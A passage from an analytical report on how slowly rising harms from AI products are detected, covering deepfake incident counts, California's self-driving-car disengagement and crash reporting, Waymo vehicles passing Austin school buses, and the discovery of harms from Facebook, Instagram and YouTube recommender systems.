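Every version shows a low period followed by a higher one, as Abraham and colleagues emphasise, but so does the raw count. The claim of an early warning depends on when the higher period begins. That date varies by 16 months across versions, and in the latest version it coincides with the surge in the raw count.

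The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two popular face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Roop's GitHub page was created on 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's on 17 August 2023. Those dates are 14 and 17 months after the break, so neither release can explain it. The paper's appendix also describes Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion".

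GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. They reflect programmers' interest in eight projects, and are a poor guide to how many fake videos people made or how much they used commercial services that need no programming. The method assumes that doubling the star index doubles the expected number of incidents. If stars jumped in 2023, the expected number for that year would rise too, and part of the surge in incidents would count as normal. This could make 2022 look unusually bad by comparison.

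The correction may also hide a later rise. From February to September 2025, there were 13.2 incidents a month, about twice as many as in the previous two years. But in the lower-penalty version, the adjusted series fell back almost to its long-run average because the star index had grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the measure of exposure had grown too fast.

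Their policy conclusions are based on even less data. They credit an August 2020 change in TikTok's rules with a large and statistically significant fall in risk, based on the three months before it and the three months after. At roughly 0.3 incidents a month, each period would contain about one incident.

### Should experts declare the phase?

Abraham and colleagues call their own statistical method and similar ones "inadequate for risk determinations". They propose that expert panels declare which phase a harm has reached, using the models as one input. Health authorities made similar judgements during the Covid-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete and governments could not wait for better ones.

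They also argue that somebody will make such declarations anyway. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. A panel would at least have to explain how it reached its judgement.

To show that experts could succeed where the model had failed, Abraham and colleagues analyzed the self-driving-car incidents themselves. They excluded Teslas, which had human supervision, focused on California, and read the reports to see which companies were operating when. They identified three turning points, which were Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They consider two of these a match for important change points in the DMV record. The nearest DMV change points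 are December 2021, six months before the date given for Cruise's arrival, and August 2023, two months before its withdrawal.

The exercise supports part of the researchers' case. Someone who reads the reports will know that Cruise stopped driving, and won't mistake the coverage that followed for a rise in crashes. But the test was not blind, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and had the DMV record to compare with. The paper doesn't describe an independent panel.

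The bigger problem is that Abraham and colleagues assumed companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. This may be reasonable for self-driving cars, but it rules out a rising incident rate from the start, which is what a monitor most needs to detect. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

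In a fairer test, researchers would give outside experts only the incidents the database had recorded by a certain date, ask them to declare a phase, and repeat this every few months. The researchers could then compare the declarations with California's collision rates. They could also add an artificial rise to some versions of the data and measure how long each panel of experts took to notice it. Until someone does this, it's hard to say whether experts would detect a slow rise sooner than an algorithm.

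### What incident databases can do

Databases are probably most useful for showing that a new kind of harm exists. Atherton's 2026 batch includes two cases in Florida in which scammers reportedly used AI-generated images of a family's missing dog to demand money for a fake vet bill. Few people would have thought to look for this scam in advance, and one well-documented case is enough reason to monitor for it.

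The entries also contain details that a count leaves out, such as how the scammer found the family and what the image showed. Those details help in writing a case definition. A payment company or police force could then apply that definition to its own records to help answer the kind of monitoring question that Mengesha and colleagues recommend.

A database also gives a lower bound on the number of incidents. If the reports are accurate, at least two families in Florida were targeted. For a very severe harm, even a low minimum may be enough to justify an investigation without an estimate of exposure. Many entries record only allegations, though, so someone has to check them before relying on even the minimum.

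A lower bound of zero gives very little information about how many incidents occurred. The AI Incident Database had no self-driving-car incidents in 46 of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, but they report that California recorded at least one collision in each of those months.

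## Self-driving cars: disengagements, crashes and repeated small violations

California has required self-driving-car companies to report collisions. For about ten years, companies testing there also had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the moments when the system handed over control or a human test driver took it. Anyone could use these reports to calculate each company's disengagements per mile. Probably no other AI product in public use has counts this good, but people disagreed about what they meant for as long as the reports existed.

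### What counted as a disengagement

The state's rule applied when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company decided which takeovers qualified. Taking over to park for lunch didn't count, but taking over because a cyclist looked unpredictable might.

Google, whose project later became Waymo, drove 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015 and reported 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the system detected a fault, and in the other 69 the driver stepped in for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. Those 13 were probably the most informative events in the report, but Google used its own simulator and judged the results itself, and other companies were not required to run similar simulations.

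Researchers used the reports to follow the industry's progress. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covers 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from 12 companies over 1.1 million miles. It traces 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system, which a crash count could not have shown. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) examines trends and triggers in the reports from 2014 to 2017. It describes the data as fragmented and attributes some of the problems to the regulations.

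Banerjee and colleagues' data show 127 disengagements per crash. By the rough test for precursors, if at least 9% of disengagements shared a cause with crashes, counting disengagements would reveal a rise in crashes sooner than counting the crashes themselves. The true share may well have been lower. In many of the early crashes, another driver ran into the back of a self-driving car at low speed, and how often test drivers take over is a poor guide to how often that happens.

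### How the figure can improve while the risk does not

Waymo said in 2020 that the disengagement figure gave no useful insight into its system and did not distinguish it from competitors' systems. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of its rival Cruise, made a similar argument that year. The companies argued that the number depends on where the cars drive, what the company is testing and how cautious its drivers are.

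The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a company drives a million miles a year, and its system needs a takeover once every 5,000 miles in the city and once every 50,000 miles on freeways.

| | City miles | Freeway miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 800,000 | 200,000 | 164 | 6,100 |
| More freeway driving | 200,000 | 800,000 | 56 | 17,900 |
| Same roads, but drivers wait longer | 800,000 | 200,000 | 82 | 12,200 |

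In the second row, the figure nearly triples, although the system is no better on either kind of road. In the third, it doubles because the company has told its drivers to give the car more time before they step in. If one of the 82 takeovers they skipped would have prevented a crash, the testing became more dangerous that same year.

Waymo's reported disengagement rate moved in the other direction, from 21 in 628,839 miles in 2020 (one every 30,000 miles) to 292 in 2.3 million miles in 2021 (one every 8,000), as it expanded its testing in San Francisco. The change is too big to be chance, but harder streets can explain it. Small counts also made comparisons unreliable. AutoX, a Chinese company, reported a single disengagement in 50,108 miles in 2021, which looked far better than Waymo's record. With only one event, its true rate could easily have been as high as one every 11,000 miles.

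The companies were right that disengagement counts could not be used to rank them, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. A company that kept its routes and its instructions to drivers the same could still have learned a good deal from a rise in its own count. Readers of the public reports could not distinguish such a rise from one caused by a change of route.

### What California counts now

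California approved rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any switch out of autonomous mode, including routine ones. Google had read the rule much more narrowly, which may be the best evidence that the counts weren't comparable.

Companies report system failures instead of disengagements. A case counts only if a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. The DMV adopted this measure after stakeholders argued that it would avoid reports of routine takeovers. It should be less noisy, but the company still has to decide what was a malfunction. The measure also misses cases where a car works as designed but does the wrong thing, and it can't cover cars without a test driver.

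Other parts of the rules partly fill that gap. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report miles travelled, hard braking, collisions and immobilisations, which happen when a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to move it. Police can also now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for these notices and 72 hours as the deadline for companies to respond.

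The notices may be the most valuable change for detecting slow rises, because someone outside the company decides that the event happened. Their number will also depend on how many police officers know about the procedure, so it will probably rise in the first year or two for that reason alone. The old disengagement figures can't serve as a baseline for any of the new measures.

### The federal crash-reporting order

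The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and some driver-assistance systems since June 2021. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025, NHTSA extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. These rules were in effect when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo filed its report on 28 January.

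Unlike the incident databases, the order doesn't depend on news coverage, but it doesn't collect mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage figures from another source. The 2025 change also reduced the share of minor crashes that get reported, so total counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable. The order doesn't require a report when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because that isn't a crash.

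### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to deaths. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

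Those distances looked absurd in 2016, but they no longer do. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's total at over 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. At that pace, Waymo would reach 275 million miles in early 2027, or sooner if its fleet kept growing.

The rule of three applies only when the count is zero, and whether Waymo's count is zero depends on the case definition. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody seriously blames the Waymo. But if the definition is "involved in a fatal crash", the count is one, and the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

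Differences in injury rates can be detected sooner than differences in death rates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because the cars had only two such crashes, but even a 39% reduction would be a big improvement on human drivers.

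The comparison covers only surface streets, so more miles there won't show how safe the cars are on freeways. On 17 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" there after recent incidents. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good average does not excuse particular dangerous behaviour. He also points out that Waymo has driven too few miles to establish its death rate.

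A low crash rate also makes an increase slow to detect. Two serious crashes in 56.7 million miles is about 3.7 a year at two million miles a week. If that rate doubled, the refined version of the formula gives a delay of about 15 months before an alarm set to allow one false alarm in ten years would go off. Waymo would still look much safer than human drivers throughout that time.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

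In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and wait until the bus moves again. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera company sends video of possible violations to police, who confirm them before issuing a $300 ticket. The district mails each ticket to the car's registered owner, so Waymo receives the tickets for its own cars.

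Waymo says the problem began after the first day of school, but the school district's videos may include violations from that day. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 videos to between 19 August 2025, when school started, and 14 November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

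Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and links 12 tickets to the fault, all from 25 September onwards. If all 12 were in Austin, the other seven of the district's 19 violations had some other cause. A parent would count every violation, but an engineer looking for one bug would count only the 12 and miss anything else that was making the cars pass buses.

Also on 22 September, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, with a media report of this event as its only recorded incident. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done the same thing before.

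The Austin school district had recorded the violations on video but had not looked for them. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police official explains that bus drivers had reported nothing and that the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage. The district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations on 29 October. By then Waymo's engineers had already found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. The company decided on 30 October to send out an urgent fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

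On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote again, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). There had now been 19 violations, or 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working, but its evidence didn't yet show that, because the latest violation was on 14 November and some cars did not have the fix until the 17th. Waymo refused to stop driving at school times. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which made no further change to the cars because the fix was already installed.

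### Did the violations stop?

The violations continued at first. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes a video from 1 December in which a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists three more violations that month, and another on 12 January brought the district's total to 24.

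The January case had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The November fix could not have prevented this, but the incident still counted under the district's rule, which covers cars that pass buses for any reason.

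The district counted five violations between 17 November and mid-January, a lower rate than before. Allowing for Thanksgiving and the winter break, that period had about six weeks of school, and the old rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced nine. But even if nothing had improved, there would be five or fewer by chance about one time in nine, so the district could not have known from its own count whether the fix had helped.

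Later evidence is more encouraging. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March 2026, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus tickets since that month. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between then and early November. If Waymo is right and Austin's cameras kept running, the rate there is below about 0.15 a week by the rule of three, a tenth of the earlier rate.

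On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator knows about happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential in the filing. If the regulator's list includes Austin's first 19 incidents, it must also include at least 20 later ones, far more than the handful Austin has made public. The rest may come from other cities or from Waymo's own records. NHTSA also uses a wider definition, which includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load.

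Even if most cases came after the fix, the rate could have fallen sharply. The faulty software was on the road for about 13 weeks before the fix was complete, while NHTSA has since had up to a year to collect later cases, from a growing fleet that many more people were watching. To calculate the rate, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. It asked for this figure for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the answer is not public.

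The same missing number makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had issued more than 6,700 tickets in total since August, so Waymo accounted for about 1 in 350. That could be more or less than its share of the traffic. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo has claimed that its November software does better than human drivers around school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that when parents complained, a spokesperson instead said that Waymo has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. That figure may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

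### When an alarm would have gone off

Suppose the seven unexplained violations were spread evenly from August to November, and the 12 linked to the fault were added from 25 September. Austin's cameras would then have recorded about one violation every two weeks before that date and about 2.2 per week after it. A CUSUM designed to detect that rise, with one false alarm in ten years, takes about four weeks to do so. It would have raised an alarm in the second half of October, after NHTSA had opened its inquiry and around the time Waymo found the fault.

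That alarm also needs a baseline, which nobody had. The first five weeks of term would have supplied only about three violations, and using them as the baseline would treat them as normal. The district could instead have set a tolerable rate, as banks do with fraud. If it accepted one violation every ten weeks from any one owner and wanted to catch a rate of one a week, each violation would add 2.3 to the running total and each week would subtract 0.9. With a threshold of 6.25, four violations in three weeks would trigger the alarm. On the same assumptions, this alarm would have sounded in early October, about two weeks before the federal inquiry.

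Two weeks is a modest gain, and it could easily change with the exact dates of the violations. The district could have saved more time by sorting its own tickets by owner name. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that only 1% of ticketed drivers reoffend, so an owner with several tickets in the first month of term would have stood out, though a rental company might have too. Waymo was also receiving the tickets and could have sorted them the same way.

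Responding to the later violations took much longer than detecting them. The cameras recorded a new violation two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall eleven months after that. A better alarm rule would not have shortened that wait, because everyone involved already knew about the violations.

### What other AI products lack

The law on school buses did much to speed up the first discovery. It gave the district a case definition that a police officer could apply to a short video without having to establish whether the car had harmed anyone. Few of the slow harms from chatbots are covered by such a clear rule.

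The district's cameras mattered as much, because they ran whether or not anybody suspected Waymo and identified each car's owner from its number plate. Without them, the public evidence in October would have been one phone video from Atlanta and the company's own statements. Outsiders rarely have a comparable record of chatbot conversations, and users who have come to trust a chatbot may not want to share theirs.

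Waymo also knew which software each car was running, had recordings of the drives, and could compare rates before and after a release, which is how it found the fault within weeks. Companies that run chatbots can usually do all of this with their own logs. But they rarely face an outside body, like the school district, that keeps a second set of records, or a regulator that can demand to know how many times their product encountered the situation in question.

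## How harms from recommender systems were discovered

Recommender systems choose which posts and videos each person sees on social media. They have been in mass use for longer than chatbots, so there is more history of how their harms were discovered. Infuriating posts are not regulated the way driving is, and nobody outside the company records who saw what. The discoveries came from company surveys, local activists, leaked memos and lawsuits. Together, these sources provide enough dates to estimate how long each discovery took.

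### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site's main feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said research had shown that such interactions were better for people than passively watching videos. Facebook also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

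Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe Facebook's new system for scoring posts. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post that started an argument with 100 significant comments scored as much as a post with 3,000 likes.

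The first sign of trouble came within about six months, when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the share of negative posts from a Polish political party had risen from 50% to 80%, and that the party blamed the algorithm.

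These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and political parties that ran nasty posts had a reason to blame the algorithm. But Facebook's own researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. The evidence from Spain is weaker. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but that period began before the ranking change, and the clashes could explain the rise.

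The company's main measures did not reveal the harm. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. An angry comment counted as much as a kind one, so the measure could rise along with the harm. Comparing users on the old and new rankings would also have missed part of the problem, because both groups see the angrier posts that publishers write in response to the new ranking.

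In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. Staff proposed extending the change. According to a memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it greatly reduced interaction. The *Washington Post* later reported that Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts. In January 2025 it announced that it would recommend more political content again.

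The public learned of the memos in September 2021. Outsiders had noticed part of the pattern by 2019, when a report found that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages (Nieman Lab, 2021). But they could not see the company's user surveys or compare the old ranking with the new.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. He is surely right, but his reply doesn't address whether the change made them worse. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any algorithm in some way and that a team worked to limit the damage. That team had found the problem and tested a partial remedy, but it lacked the authority to apply it when that would reduce engagement.

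### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The price of a SIM card then fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and by 2018 Facebook had about 18 million active users there. Many of them saw posts attacking the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

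Local groups had been warning Facebook for almost five years. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists about a dozen warnings. The first was in November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar group MIDO raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. In March 2015, at a lunch at Facebook's headquarters, an employee asked Matt Schissler, an academic working in Yangon, whether the site could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff that Facebook might play the part that radio had played in Rwanda.

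Facebook's reporting system could hardly have detected the rise in hate speech in Myanmar. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million users in the country, or one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. The form for reporting a post was at first in English. In one case, activists reported a photograph of an aid worker that had been posted with a comment calling him a traitor. Facebook rejected the complaint, and the activists waited six weeks to learn that this was because they had reported the photograph and not the comment above it.

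All this meant that only a small share of harms was reported while exposure grew quickly. Nobody has published figures that would separate the effect of that growth from a rise in the rate of harm. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and regretted that the company could not provide data on the spread of hate speech there.

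That year Facebook also commissioned a study from BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) is based on documents, interviews with Facebook staff and discussions with about 60 people affected by the site or working on the problem. BSR concluded that people used Facebook to incite violence, but the relationship between posts and violence was not fully understood. It did not judge how well Facebook's policies worked in practice because that was outside its remit.

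Neither inquiry established what the recommender had done. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN mission, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. Leaked documents provided better evidence. In 2020 Facebook investigated a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya preacher it had banned two years earlier, and found that over 70% of the views came from the feature that plays a suggested video next. This shows that the recommender was spreading hate in 2020, but not how much it had contributed in 2017. Some of the hate was also part of an organised campaign. *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign* (Koumjian, 2024) describes a covert network of Facebook pages through which the army spread it.

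Facebook accepted much of the criticism. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond". Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, agreed for the company that it had not done enough before 2018. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military individuals and organisations, and by November it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages.

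Warofka also reports that Facebook found 63% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. This is progress in finding posts before users do, but the percentage excludes posts that neither Facebook nor users found, so it could be 63% even if nine in ten hate speech posts went unfound.

By 2015, Facebook had enough information to justify hiring more people who could read the posts, but no one at the company had to respond to it. Aela Callan, a film-maker, met a Facebook vice president in 2013. He put her in touch with colleagues, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. During riots in Mandalay in July 2014, Facebook didn't answer activists' messages while people were being killed. But when the government blocked the site, Schissler wrote to a contact at Facebook about it and got an immediate reply.

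### Instagram and teenagers

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, surveyed teenagers about the app for several years before the public saw any of the results. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* (2021), the *Wall Street Journal* published its story about the results in the same week as the ranking memos. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied both sets of documents.

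In a 2019 slide, researchers at Instagram's parent company wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company later objected that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. This objection to the wording was fair, since a third of girls with a problem may be a much smaller share of all girls. The company also said that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But a product used by many millions of teenagers can harm a great many of them even if it helps more.

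These surveys could not establish whether Instagram caused the harms teenagers reported, because they relied on the teenagers' own judgment of its effects. A single survey also cannot show whether a harm is escalating.

A larger survey in 2021 exposed a gap in how Meta measured harm. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, told the US Senate in 2023 that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's public reports instead gave the share of views that contained rule-breaking content, which was about 0.05% for bullying on Instagram in late 2021.

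If each post has a 0.05% chance of containing bullying, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week has about a 40% chance of seeing bullying that week. Many bad experiences also break no written rule, or happen in private messages. Meta said that surveys like Béjar's had led it to add features such as warnings on hurtful comments. These surveys already gave the company a way to measure harm per person instead of per view.

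ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) describes the case of a 20-year-old woman in Los Angeles who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and the penalty in that case was $375 million.

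American law largely shields companies from liability for what users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design, such as endless feeds and videos that start by themselves. The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed its appeal in July. YouTube said it would appeal too, and Meta also planned to appeal in New Mexico. Meta says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

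A third trial opened in Oakland in August. Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, reports that four states accused Meta of knowing its products could hook children and lying about the danger. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and adopt stronger safety measures for children. Later that day, Ortutay, Chan and Huamani put the sum at up to $18 billion in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. Other lawsuits continue.

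The Oakland trial ended in a settlement before the jury reached a verdict. The Los Angeles jury did reach one, but a verdict about one woman can't show how common such harm is or whether it was rising. The lawsuits have helped detection more by making company documents public. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed. If it had published the study, researchers could have debated the method five years earlier.

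### YouTube and extremism

Outsiders did most of the investigating of YouTube's recommendations. In early 2018 Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, publicised results from a program that followed the site's recommendations from video to video, and argued that the recommendations favoured divisive and conspiratorial content. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules. By December it reported, using data that only it had, that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

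Researchers then investigated whether YouTube led people towards extremism. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) collected more than 70 million public comments on 349 channels, which they sorted into groups ranging from mainstream media to the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". Many users who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. When the researchers followed recommendations without logging in, they could reach alt-right channels through suggested channels but not through suggested videos. YouTube rejected the paper's method and conclusions, and said the work did not reflect its recent changes.

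In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of those who watched news on the site. They tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations were systematically responsible for their viewing.

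Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) had 1,181 volunteers install software that recorded both the YouTube videos they watched and the ones recommended to them. The main finding is the paper's title, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. People who did not subscribe to such channels rarely received recommendations for them. About 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

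That 0.6% is about seven people. A study of this size can describe typical viewers well, but it can't rule out a rare harm. Even if recommendations had drawn none of the 1,181 participants into extremism, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400 by the rule of three, which would be half a million people among 200 million American users.

Automated test accounts avoid the need for volunteers. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them, each trained on videos with a particular political slant. Channels the researchers classed as problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, but 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people and then had them follow only recommendations. On average, the accounts watched less partisan material than the people did.

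| Method | When the data were collected | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment trails | Mostly before the 2019 changes | The same person over several years | Everyone who never comments, and how commenters found a video |
| Browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | What a large sample watched, and where else they went | Phones, and the recommendations people saw but ignored |
| Recording software | 2020 | Recommendations and what people did with them | Rare paths, because the sample is small |
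| Test accounts | After 2019 | What the system offers to a chosen kind of user | Whether a real person would click |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from studies measuring different things. People can move towards extremism, as the comments suggest, without recommendations causing it. A system can also recommend extreme videos to many test accounts while few real users watch them.

The 2019 changes also make the results harder to interpret, because every study in the table that recorded personalised recommendations did so after them. If YouTube once pushed people towards extremism and then largely stopped, the comment trails and the later results could both be right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the changes may explain their findings. There is fairly good evidence that from 2020 onwards recommendations seldom drew in uninterested viewers. The question may never be settled for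 earlier years, because nobody outside the company saved a baseline.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

One remedy is to run test accounts continuously. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this on TikTok for about six months, ending just after the 2024 US presidential election. They ran 323 experiments in three states, covering about 394,000 videos. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more material from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. This result doesn't show whether the skew did any harm, but a record like this would let a later auditor see whether recommendations had changed.

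Limited access to data still restricts what outsiders can learn about online harms in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) follows 232 Facebook posts, found between August 2025 and July 2026, that were serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half disappeared before the group reported any of them, and over a third were still public after a month. The group found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so they are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate overall rates. The group also planned to measure how far Facebook's algorithm spread such posts, but gave up after months of monitoring because the platforms released too little information.

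### How long each discovery took

The table uses the first warning on public record, which may not have been the first. Bloomberg reported in 2019, for example, that YouTube staff had raised concerns internally before outsiders did.

| Case | Start of the change or harm | First warning on record | Who saw it, and how | Public by | Main product change | From warning to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
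| Facebook's ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Company data scientists, by surveying users | September 2021 | Spring 2020, for some topics | Nearly 2 years |
| Facebook in Myanmar | By June 2012 | November 2012 | Local activists, by reading posts | June 2014 | August 2018, with bans and more reviewers | Nearly 6 years |
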